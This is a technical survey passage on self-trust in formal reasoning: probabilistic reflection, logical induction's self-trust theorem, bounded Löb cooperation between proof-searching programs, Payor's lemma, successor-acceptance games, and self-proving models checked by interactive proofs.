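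The obvious way to tie them together, as *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, is to require for all rational numbers a and b that

a < P(A) < b if and only if P(a < P⌜A⌝ < b) = 1.

No coherent P satisfies this requirement. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence G is provably equivalent to P⌜G⌝ < 1. If P(G) < 1, the requirement assigns probability 1 to P⌜G⌝ < 1, and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) = 1, then P⌜G⌝ < 1 also has probability 1, and reading the requirement from right to left gives P(G) < 1, which is again a contradiction.

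The second half of this argument needs the right-to-left direction, but dropping that direction is not enough to avoid inconsistency if the system still knows its exact probabilities. If P(G) were 1, the system would be certain that P⌜G⌝ = 1, and therefore certain that G is false. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves a formal version of this. It shows that a minimal set of axioms for a probability predicate that applies to sentences about itself is inconsistent with the principle that if A has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that A has probability 1. This principle is the probabilistic counterpart of D3, the condition that whatever is provable is provably provable.

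### Knowing a probability only up to an interval

The 2013 draft keeps the left-to-right direction and uses only open intervals, which leave out their endpoints:

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P⌜A⌝ < b) = 1.

A system that satisfies this principle knows each of its probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not necessarily exactly. If it gives positive probability to a ≤ P⌜A⌝ ≤ b, then a ≤ P(A) ≤ b is true.

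Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, works through a sentence H that is equivalent to "this sentence has probability less than 30%". If P(H) were 0.2, the system would assign probability 1 to the statement that P⌜H⌝ is below 0.3, which is equivalent to H, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were 0.4, the system would assign that statement probability 0, so P(H) would be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.3. The system then assigns probability 1 to P⌜H⌝ lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and likewise for every narrower interval around 0.3, but the principle doesn't determine which side of 0.3 it is on. The system can assign probability 0.3 to P⌜H⌝ being slightly below 0.3 and 0.7 to its being slightly above. H is true only in the first case, so its probability is 0.3.

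This shows that the principle can hold for one paradoxical sentence. To show that some P satisfies it for all sentences at once, the draft uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It assigns to each candidate distribution Q the set of all coherent distributions that describe Q correctly, meaning that they give probability 1 to every statement of the form a < P⌜A⌝ < b that is true of Q. The aim is to find a Q that belongs to its own set. The theorem guarantees one if the sets are nonempty and convex and a further condition holds: when a sequence of candidates approaches a limit, and distributions that describe those candidates correctly also approach a limit, the second limit describes the first correctly.

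The intervals are open because of the further condition. Suppose the candidates assign A the probabilities 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001 and so on. Any open interval around 0.3 contains all but finitely many of these values, so the statement that P⌜A⌝ lies in it has probability 1 from some point on, and also in the limit. The statement that P⌜A⌝ is exactly 0.3 is false of every candidate, so it has probability 0 for each of them and also in the limit, where it should have probability 1.

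### What the weaker principle costs

The proof shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to compute one. P also cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the principle, since a contradiction would follow. A designer can therefore know that the system describes itself accurately even though the system cannot assign that claim probability 1.

Another drawback is that, according to *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, every coherent distribution that satisfies the principle and extends Peano arithmetic gives probability 0 to the standard model, the ordinary natural numbers. The sentence G above shows why. Its probability must be 1, since any lower value would make it certain. So the system is certain that P⌜G⌝ is less than 1, but also that it is greater than 0.9, greater than 0.99, and so on for every finite string of nines.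 The gap between P⌜G⌝ and 1 must then be a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive fraction, and such a number exists only if there are also "infinite" whole numbers. Herreshoff's descending theories have a similar defect, since they prove every instance of a generalisation and also prove that the generalisation fails.

The principle also permits bad decisions. A commenter on the announcement imagines an agent choosing between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $10 if a particular sentence is false and nothing if it is true. The sentence is equivalent to "this sentence has probability less than 10%", so its probability is 0.1 and the gamble's expected payoff is $9. Yet some distribution satisfies all the conditions and still leads the agent to take the $5. Under that distribution, the agent is certain to take the $5, and the tiny probability it assigns to gambling falls mostly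 on cases where the sentence is true. The principle constrains the agent's overall beliefs but hardly constrains what it believes would follow from an action it is certain not to take.

Yudkowsky wrote that the result did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would take a computable version of the result and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using that version.

### Löb's theorem with probabilities

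In the same year, Stuart Armstrong asked whether Löb's theorem still holds when "A is provable" becomes "A has probability at least 1 − a", for some number a below 1. In this version, a system that can prove "if A has probability at least 1 − a, then A" would also be able to prove A.

The usual proof fails at D3. Suppose the Löb sentence L is equivalent to "if L has probability at least 0.95, then A". If the system's self-knowledge is accurate only to within a margin, then from "L has probability at least 0.951" it can infer only that L almost certainly has probability at least, for example, 0.95. The derivation therefore yields "if L has probability at least 0.951, then A". This is weaker than L because its condition is harder to meet, so it cannot be used to establish L. The margin can be arbitrarily small but must be greater than zero.

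The flaw in the proof left open whether the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem was true, but Armstrong also gave a counterexample. Let A be a contradiction. A system that knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 can prove that A has probability below 0.9. It can therefore prove "if A has probability at least 0.9, then A", because the condition is false. If the theorem held, the system could then prove A.

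With ordinary provability, "if ⊥ is provable, then ⊥" is the consistency statement that a consistent theory cannot prove. The probabilistic counterpart is easy to prove. This doesn't contradict Gödel, because the counterpart is about probabilities, and the system may still doubt the ordinary consistency statement. Armstrong's result removes one argument against probabilistic self-trust, but it doesn't show that an agent should believe a claim merely because its successor is 90% sure of it. Such trust requires a link between the successor's confidence and the truth, and in 2013 no one had proved such a link for any algorithm.

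### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues supplied an algorithm for assigning probabilities to claims that thinking alone could settle, such as whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about such claims. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner needs a way to assign probabilities before doing the calculation and to improve them as it thinks.

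Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. On each day n, every sentence A has a market price Pₙ(A) between 0 and 1. A share of A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs more and more theorems. In the standard example, by day n it has output every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

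A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the market price. It is efficient if a program can write out its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. On day n, a trader's holdings have a net worth under each assignment of truth values that respects the logical connectives and agrees with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these net worths, over all days and assignments, never fall below some fixed amount, such as −$5, but have no upper limit.

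A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. If a market kept pricing provable sentences at 40 cents and a fast program could list them, a trader could buy a share of each, make 60 cents whenever a proof appeared, and limit its risk by holding only a few unsettled shares at a time. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price such sentences near $1, often long before the proofs appear.

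Each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and otherwise sold would trade at every price. If its orders instead change smoothly from buying to selling as the price rises, it makes no trade at some price in between. The algorithm combines the efficient traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and relies on this continuity to set prices at which the large trader has nothing to gain. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting market is a computable logical inductor.

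### What a logical inductor knows about its own prices

The language can describe computations, and the market is a computation, so there are sentences about the market's own prices. The introspection theorem, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) also states, concerns the prices of these sentences. Take a sequence of sentences Aₙ, sequences of probabilities aₙ and bₙ, and a sequence of positive rational numbers δₙ that tends to 0, all of which a program can generate efficiently. Then there are positive numbers εₙ, also tending to 0, such that for every n:

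- if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(Aₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(Aₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ
- if Pₙ(Aₙ) is not between aₙ − δₙ and bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(Aₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

If a price is clearly inside or clearly outside an interval, the market assigns a probability near 1 to whichever is true. The theorem gives no guarantee for prices within δₙ of an endpoint. This result resembles the 2013 principle, but an algorithm achieves it. The tradeoff is that near-certainty replaces certainty and improves only as n grows.

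Paradoxical sentences end up in the gap. Suppose the nth sentence in a sequence is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.5. The prices then tend to 0.5. The probability the market assigns to the price being between 0.49 and 0.51 gets close to 1, but the probability it assigns to the price being below 0.5 stays near 0.5.

A logical inductor can also be confident, in a limited sense, that its axioms are consistent. If they are, then for any computable function f, the probability it gives to "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 as n grows. But the probability it gives to "no proof of a contradiction exists" stays below 1 even in the limit, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that its axioms do not prove. This is a milder form of Weaver's puzzle about instances and generalisations, in which each instance becomes nearly certain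 but the generalisation keeps a probability between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both have probabilities that are coherent in the limit and become certain of every generalisation whose instances it keeps confirming.

### The self-trust theorem

Defining trust in a future self requires a way to specify a future day. A deferral function f assigns to each day n a later day f(n), which must be computable in time polynomial in f(n). The functions n + 1, 2n and 2ⁿ all qualify. Very distant days are allowed because the time limit depends on f(n), not on n. The limit excludes functions so slow to compute that day f(n) would pass before a trader could work out that it was the day to act.

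The theorems also use Eₙ(X), the market's expected value on day n for a quantity X between 0 and 1, computed from the prices of sentences such as "X > 0.3". One theorem is the counterpart of van Fraassen's averaging rule: for any efficiently generated sentences Aₙ, the difference between Pₙ(Aₙ) and Eₙ(P_f(n)(Aₙ)) tends to 0. As n grows, the price of Aₙ on day n approaches the expected value, on day n, of its price on day f(n).

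That rule is compatible with a reasoner who gets the average right but misjudges the individual cases. The self-trust theorem goes further and considers only the cases where the future price is high. It uses a weight w, called a continuous threshold indicator, which depends on a threshold p and a width δ:

- w = 0 if the future price is p or less
- w = (future price − p) / δ if the future price is between p and p + δ
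- w = 1 if the future price is p + δ or more.

With a threshold of 0.90 and a width of 0.02, the weights are as follows.

| Future price | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.905 | 0.25 |
| 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 1 |

Let f be a deferral function, Aₙ an efficiently generated sequence of sentences, and δₙ an efficiently generated sequence of positive rational widths. Let pₙ be rational thresholds, which may depend continuously on the market's prices up to day n. Let wₙ be the weight for the future price P_f(n)(Aₙ), and let 1(Aₙ) be 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is that

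Eₙ(1(Aₙ) × wₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ),

where ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right tends to 0 as n grows. Dividing by Eₙ(wₙ) gives an approximate reading: given that it will later have a probability above pₙ for Aₙ, the inductor now gives Aₙ a probability of at least about pₙ.

For example, suppose the inductor gives a 50% chance to a future price of 0.80, 30% to 0.91 and 20% to 0.95. With the weights above, the expected weight is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35, so the right side is 0.90 × 0.35 = 0.315. If the inductor trusts its future prices, it gives the sentence a 91% chance of being true when the future price is 0.91 and a 95% chance when it is 0.95. The left side is then 0.15 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.3265, which is above 0.315. If it gave the sentence only a 60% chance when the future price is 0.95, the left side would be 0.2565, which is too low.

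An inductor that kept making that mistake would lose money. A trader could buy, at today's low price, a contract that pays $w if the sentence is true, then sell w shares of the sentence on day f(n) for more than 90 cents each. The shares sold cancel out the contract, so the trader keeps the difference whether or not the sentence is true. This trade adapts the Dutch book against agents who violate Reflection. Briggs objected that a person may have good reason to distrust their later self, but a logical inductor has no such reason in the long run, because no efficient trader can exploit its later prices either.

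### Why a sharp threshold fails

The theorem would be false if w were 1 whenever the future price is above 0.90 and 0 otherwise. For each day n, let Dₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day n + 1 is 0.90 or less. That price must approach 0.90 as n grows. If it kept falling well below 0.90, traders could profit by buying Dₙ, which would be true, and if it kept rising well above, they could profit by selling Dₙ, which would be false. On day n, the market therefore assigns a probability of about 90% to Dₙ, and about 10% to the price of Dₙ being above 0.90 the next day.

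With the sharp threshold, the left side of the inequality is the probability that Dₙ is true and its price is above 0.90. Both can't hold at once, so the left side tends to 0. The right side is about 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, so the inequality fails and continues to fail as n grows.

The continuous weight avoids this because the price of Dₙ exceeds 0.90 only slightly. If the price is 0.9001, the weight is 0.0001 / 0.02 = 0.005, and the right side is about 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.00045. As the price approaches 0.90, the right side also tends to 0. Van Fraassen's original principle has the same flaw as the sharp version because it conditions on an exact future probability. Given that tomorrow's price of Dₙ will be exactly 0.85, Dₙ is certainly true, so its probability should be 1, but the principle sets it to 0.85.

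### What the guarantee leaves open at any finite time

All of these theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit. They require little on any particular day, because Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. One could replace its prices for the first trillion days with prices that give no weight to its future beliefs, and the new market would still satisfy the self-trust theorem. A user looking at the prices on day 1,000 therefore can't tell from the theorem alone whether the inductor's self-trust is justified yet.

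The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct may do better than the criterion requires, but they describe it as impractical, with poor convergence bounds.

The theorem is also weak where future confidence is unlikely. If the market's probability of later assigning a probability above pₙ tends to 0, then both sides of the inequality tend to 0, and it holds whether or not the market trusts its later probabilities. This gap could include rare but important cases, such as a later discovery that a plan is dangerous.

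The proofs cover an inductor's trust in its own later prices, which the same algorithm produces with more time to compute. They do not cover trust in a successor with a different design. They also do not cover choosing actions, since a logical inductor only assigns probabilities. Demski and colleagues later used logical induction in their results on tiling.

### Heuristic estimators

In their 2022 work on the presumption of independence, Christiano and colleagues considered a different kind of self-trust, in which a system trusts its arguments provisionally. Their heuristic estimators can give a best guess for any quantity X. This guess is the probability of a claim when X is defined as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The estimator takes a set of arguments because one argument can undermine another, whereas a single valid proof settles a question.

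For instance, the number of primes p up to N for which p + 2 is also prime would be roughly N / (ln N)² if the primality of p and p + 2 were independent. But if p is an odd prime, then p + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. After this and all other known corrections, the estimate is about 30% higher than N / (ln N)². Only a proof could rule out a further correction that changes the estimate completely, and the estimator's probabilities do not reflect that risk.

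Christiano and colleagues suggest that an estimator of this kind may be able to trust its own arguments without running into Löb's theorem. This is plausible because the derivation of Löb's theorem needs the principle "if A is provable, then A" to hold unconditionally, whatever is discovered later. An estimator could instead presume that its arguments are reliable, and drop that presumption for any sentence it finds to be about its own verdict. This would have to remain a presumption, because Christiano and colleagues also want an estimator to respect proofs. If it treated "whatever I can prove is true" as a proved fact in the same proof system, Löb's theorem would apply again.

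This is a conjecture about a kind of system that no one had yet built. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as estimating the sum of two quantities as the sum of their estimates, and ignoring irrelevant arguments. They knew of no estimator with all six. Simple candidates fail, including one that estimates a quantity as the midpoint between its best proven lower and upper bounds. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nothing more is provable about them, this estimator puts AB at 1/2, whereas treating them as independent would suggest 1/4. It also gives 1/2 to each of the four possible combinations of values. Exactly one combination must occur, so these estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

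Christiano and colleagues expect even a good estimator to become less accurate sometimes as it takes in more valid arguments, because an argument can reveal just one of two errors that had been cancelling out. An estimator that has taken in more arguments is therefore not always more trustworthy about a particular claim than it was before.

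## 2016 to 2026: proofs of limited length and agents that accept each other

By Löb's theorem, an agent can prove "if A is provable, then A" only when it can already prove A. Anyone who establishes this implication on independent grounds therefore gets a proof of A. Such grounds are usually missing for a claim like "the bridge will hold", since proving the claim has no effect on the bridge. But a programmer can write a program that takes an action whenever it finds a proof that it will take that action. The implication is then true by design, and anyone who reads the code can prove it.

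### Programs that read each other's code

The standard example is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs, each of which cooperates or defects. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a program a higher score whatever the other does, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will defect.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma played by programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. Two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will cooperate, but adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make them defect.

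A program called FairBot has a more robust rule. It searches for a proof in its formal theory, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the theory is consistent, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because a consistent theory can't prove a claim that running the programs would refute.

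Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough. One would expect them to defect, because each seems to be waiting for a proof that the other will cooperate, and so both searches should run out. Critch (2016) proved the result in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, for agents that a computer could run in principle. The paper reports that Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) had already obtained this kind of cooperation in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, but for idealised agents that can find proofs of any length.

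### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Write □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a claim that mentions the number k. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give the current form of Critch's theorem. Suppose that for some number k₁ the system proves

for every k > k₁, □ₖp(k) → p(k).

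Then there is a number k₂ such that, for every k > k₂, p(k) has a proof of at most k characters.

Critch made four assumptions about the proof system:

- It can represent every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k characters, as binary notation does.
- It allows abbreviations, so that a proof needs to write out a long expression only once.
- If A has a proof of k characters, then □ₖA has a proof of at most E(k) characters, and the system can prove this about itself. E must grow slowly enough that E(log k) stays far below k.

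The last assumption bounds the proof lengths in D1 and D3, the conditions that whatever is provable is provably provable. Critch expected E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in a system designed for easy checking. Duclaux and colleagues replaced the assumptions with proofs for one system, Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols for the two actions, and checked the result in Lean. The first two properties hold by construction, and their proof doesn't need abbreviations. For the fourth, they proved that E can be a polynomial of degree 16.

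The proof of the theorem follows Löb's, with a running count of characters:

1. Choose a smaller budget g(k) that is much larger than log k, but small enough that E(g(k)) is much less than k. By the diagonal lemma, there is a claim L(k) equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose L(k) has such a proof. Then the system can prove that it does, in at most E(g(k)) characters. Putting the two proofs together gives a proof of p(k) that still fits within k characters.
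3. By the hypothesis of the theorem, p(k) is then true. This establishes L(k) for every large k, in a single proof of some fixed length N.
4. To prove L(k) for one particular k, substitute that number into the general proof. This adds about log k characters, so for large k the result fits within g(k). L(k) therefore has a short enough proof, and p(k) follows.

This argument for p(k) is a single general proof of fixed length, so for large k its instance fits within k characters. Since the same proof covers every value of k, there is no need to write out the apparent regress of proofs about proofs.

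### Trust and distrust that fulfil themselves

Let p(k) be the claim that FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. The system can prove this implication from FairBot's code, for every k at once. The theorem then implies that p(k) has a proof within the budget whenever k is large enough, so both programs find it and cooperate.

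Critch also proved that two differently written programs cooperate if each one cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will. Both programs' limits on proof length must be above some threshold, and each must allow extra characters in proportion to a suitable function of the length of the other's code.

FairBot's certificate covers one fact about one program's behaviour. FairBot also has the whole proof when it acts, so it needs only the weakest grade of trust, trust in a checked certificate. It never assumes that whatever it can prove is true. We use Löb's theorem only to show, from outside FairBot, that its search for a proof will succeed.

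The same mechanism can produce defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. For large k, it defects against its own copy, by the argument above with the two actions swapped, even though its rule looks more generous than FairBot's. Another program, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large k, DIMCID defects against every program, which contradicts a 2022 claim by Critch and two co-authors that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the conditional, because the "if" part would be false. Such a proof would therefore make DIMCID defect, so by bounded Löb one exists.

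Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when FairBot, which they call DupocBot, plays CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, and swapping them throughout FairBot's code gives CupodBot's code. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the budget.

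### Payor's lemma

In 2023, Critch published a simpler route to cooperation in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, based on a lemma by James Payor:

if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The proof takes six lines.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | D1 and D2, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 |
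| 5 | □(□x → x) | D1, from line 4 |
| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 |

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it will cooperate if it verifies that it will. The lemma's assumption is that the group will cooperate once it has verified that it is trustworthy.

Löb's theorem starts from □x → x, which is line 4 here, so Payor's hypothesis is at least as strong as Löb's. For ordinary provability the two are equivalent, because Peano arithmetic proves □(□x → x) → □x. Payor's version has the advantage that its proof uses neither D3 nor a Löb sentence. It therefore holds in every normal modal logic (any logic of the box that has D1 and D2), as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out. For example, Payor's lemma holds for Feferman's provability formula, which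 satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3, while Löb's theorem fails for it.

Critch applied Payor's lemma to three agents whose theories may differ, as long as each extends Peano arithmetic. Each agent cooperates if it can prove "if all three of our theories prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". If □x means that all three theories prove x, the three rules together amount to the lemma's hypothesis, so everyone cooperates. Critch says the proof is about a third as long as one that first derives Löb's theorem.

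A commenter noticed that, under this rule, an agent would also cooperate if it proved that no proof of cooperation exists, because the conditional would then be trivially true. This can't happen when the agents share one consistent theory. By Gödel's second theorem, such a theory can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that any statement is unprovable in it.

Another comment on the post sketches a version of the lemma for proofs of limited length, but doesn't work out the lengths.

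### Accepting a successor as a game

An agent considering a successor has much the same problem as FairBot. It must rely on a program that may be as complex as itself and whose choices it can't simply predict. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017) argues from this that a good theory of cooperation between agents would also be a theory of stable self-modification. The successor case is easier in one respect because, as a commenter notes, an agent that builds its successor can inspect the real code, whereas a stranger could supply a fake.

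*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a companion post by the same writer, cousin_it, turns the idea into a small game. A program X answers whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. For simplicity, X can consult an oracle that determines whether Peano arithmetic proves a given sentence.

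A program that takes the chocolate and accepts only exact copies of itself is a winner, but it rejects a successor with one irrelevant change. A program that accepts Y when Peano arithmetic proves that Y is a winner can't accept itself, because of the Löbian obstacle.

A natural next attempt is for X to accept Y if Peano arithmetic proves the sentence S, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". If X accepts Y and X is a winner, then by definition Y is a winner, so accepting Y implies S. Since X accepts Y exactly when S is provable, Peano arithmetic proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. This argument works for any Y, so X accepts every program, including those that refuse chocolate, and is therefore a loser.

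The 2017 proposal adds a count of generations. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X takes the chocolate, and it accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X:

for every n, if X can't lose within n steps, then Y can't lose within n steps.

If Y is an exact copy of X, the statement is a tautology, so X accepts Y. X also accepts every program that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner.

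The Löbian collapse no longer happens. If X accepts Y and can't lose within n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y can't lose within n steps, which is one step short of what the rule requires. So accepting Y no longer implies the sentence X must prove.

X is a winner if Peano arithmetic is sound. It takes the chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. By the rule, no successor it accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose within two steps. Then its successors can't lose within two steps, and so on. Peano arithmetic can't prove that X is a winner, because it would then prove its own consistency. If X is a winner, it rejects programs that refuse chocolate, so there are sentences that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove, which means Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic can still prove the comparison between X and Y, which holds for a copy whether or not X is a winner.

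### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor returned to the game in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). He starts from the program that accepts only provable winners, which he calls "good" bots, and so can't accept itself.

He therefore changes what the proof has to show. Call the new property good*:

X is good* if X takes the chocolate and, whenever X accepts a successor Y, it is provable that Y is good*.

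The new bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y if it can prove that Y is good*. To accept its own copy, it has to prove "whenever I accept Y, it is provable that Y is good*". This follows from its code, since that is its test for accepting Y. The bot certifies that every future successor will come with a proof, which is enough under the definition.

The move resembles criterion OK(b), which failed because proving an action acceptable was enough to make it so. Here a bot must also take the chocolate to be good*, so a bot that refuses it is provably not good*.

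A commenter worried that many properties might fit the circular definition, so that bots using different ones would reject each other. The commenter withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all such properties are provably equivalent. The new bot also accepts Payor's original bot and every successor the original would have accepted.

Being good* guarantees an unbroken chain of chocolate only if the theory is sound, not just consistent. Suppose the bots reason in Peano arithmetic plus "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", the earlier example of a consistent but unsound theory. This theory proves that it proves everything, including that every bot is good*. The new bot would then accept a successor that takes the chocolate but accepts anyone, so the next bot in the chain could refuse the chocolate.

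Payor calls the method brittle. The new bot rejects a successor that acts on a proof that a proof exists, because accepting it would require getting from □□ to □, and the bot's theory has no general way to remove a box. He also says that the idea isn't new and that he had to fit the extra box to this problem by hand. His assessment seems fair. The bot accepts successors of its own kind because they use the test that its definition of "good*" describes, but it still has no general trust in its own theory.

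### Budgets, failed searches and hidden code

The bounded theorem guarantees that a threshold k₂ exists, but nobody has computed it for FairBot. Ignoring constants, the degree-16 bound guarantees a threshold of roughly 3 × 10³², the point above which k exceeds (log₂ k)¹⁶. The true threshold may be far lower, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so a full search is infeasible even with a modest length limit. Duclaux and colleagues call the search finite but impractical, and they proved what their programs do without running them.

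Bounded agents also have trouble with facts that are true only because a search fails. Consider a program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In a sound system the search must fail, so the program defects. If every failed search with limit k had a proof of its failure within k characters, the program could find a proof that it defects, which would make it cooperate. Proving that a search failed can therefore take more characters than the search's own limit.

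PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that both cooperate with it and defect against unconditional defectors. FairBot qualifies, but it defects against unconditional defectors only because its search for a proof that they cooperate fails. In the unbounded setting, PrudentBot can prove that this search fails by using a stronger theory that includes the consistency of Peano arithmetic. When both programs have the same limit on proof length, whether they cooperate depends on the length of the shortest proof that no contradiction has a proof of at most n characters. Duclaux and colleagues describe this as an open question.

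All these programs also need to read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each side can change what its program does without the other side noticing, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma disappears from every equilibrium in which each side picks a single program. They also ran experiments with eight programs that received only partial information about their opponents. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. When programs needed to be only 50% sure that they faced a program they would cooperate with, full cooperation became possible at a transparency of 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code. When programs needed to be certain, full cooperation required full transparency. These figures assume that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the budget.

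A parent that builds its own successor can read all of the code, but it must also be able to prove things about what the code does. This is feasible for programs a few lines long. Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks.

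## From 2024: learned models that supply certificates for single answers

Little can yet be proved about how a large neural network will behave in general, so a user who wants a guarantee may need a separate one for each answer. If the model supplies evidence with its answer, the user needs to trust only the procedure that checks the evidence. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to do this with interactive proofs, a tool from complexity theory.

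### Interactive proofs

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In these proofs, a verifier with limited computing time asks random questions, so even a much more powerful prover can't prepare false replies in advance.

A standard example is the sum-check protocol, in which the prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial over all inputs made of 0s and 1s. For g(x, y) = 2xy + 3x + y, the four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the sum is 10. The two sides do all their arithmetic modulo a large prime p:

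1. The prover sends s(x) = 8x + 1, which should equal g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 10.
2. The verifier picks a random x, such as 5, and computes s(5) = 41.
3. The prover sends t(y) = 11y + 15, which should equal g(5, y). The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 41.
4. The verifier picks a random y, such as 7, and checks that t(7) and g(5, 7) are both 92.

If the prover claims a sum other than 10, it has to send a wrong s to pass step 1. Two different straight lines agree at at most one point, so a wrong s almost certainly gives the wrong value at the random x. The prover then has to send a wrong t as well, which almost certainly fails at the random y. The verifier misses the error with probability at most 2/p. With 30 variables, the sum would have about a billion terms, but the verifier would still evaluate g only once.

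In the lecture *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026) recalls that every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. However, the honest prover may need an impractical amount of time.

### The definition of a self-proving model

Amit and colleagues start with a task in which each input x has one correct output, F*(x), and a distribution μ of inputs. The verifier V is a randomised program that runs in polynomial time. It receives an input x and an output y, questions the prover for a fixed number of rounds, and accepts or rejects. It must have two properties, where s is a small number called the soundness error:

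- Completeness: there is an honest prover with which V accepts (x, F*(x)) with probability 1, for every x.
- Soundness: if y ≠ F*(x), then V accepts (x, y) with probability at most s, for every x and every prover.

Soundness covers even provers that know V's code and have unlimited computing power.

A model P is β-self-proving if

Pr[V accepts (x, y) after questioning P] ≥ β,

where x is a random input from μ and y is P's answer to it. V's two properties hold for every input, while β is an average over inputs. Since a wrong answer passes with probability at most s, a β-self-proving model answers correctly with probability at least β − s.

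The soundness error s bounds the probability that V accepts a given wrong answer, so the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose s is 1% and a poor model is right on only 1% of inputs. Out of 10,000 answers, about 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. V might accept 99 of the wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers could be wrong. Repeating the conversation with fresh random choices solves this problem. If V has to accept three times in a row, a wrong answer passes with probability at most one in a million.

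A self-proving model does not require self-trust, because the user relies on an outside verifier to check each answer. If the user skipped the check because the model usually passes it, only the average guarantee would remain.

### Two training methods

Transcript Learning trains a model on records of conversations in which an honest prover convinces V. Each record contains an input, the correct answer, V's questions and the prover's replies. The model learns to predict each record one token at a time, as a language model learns from ordinary text.

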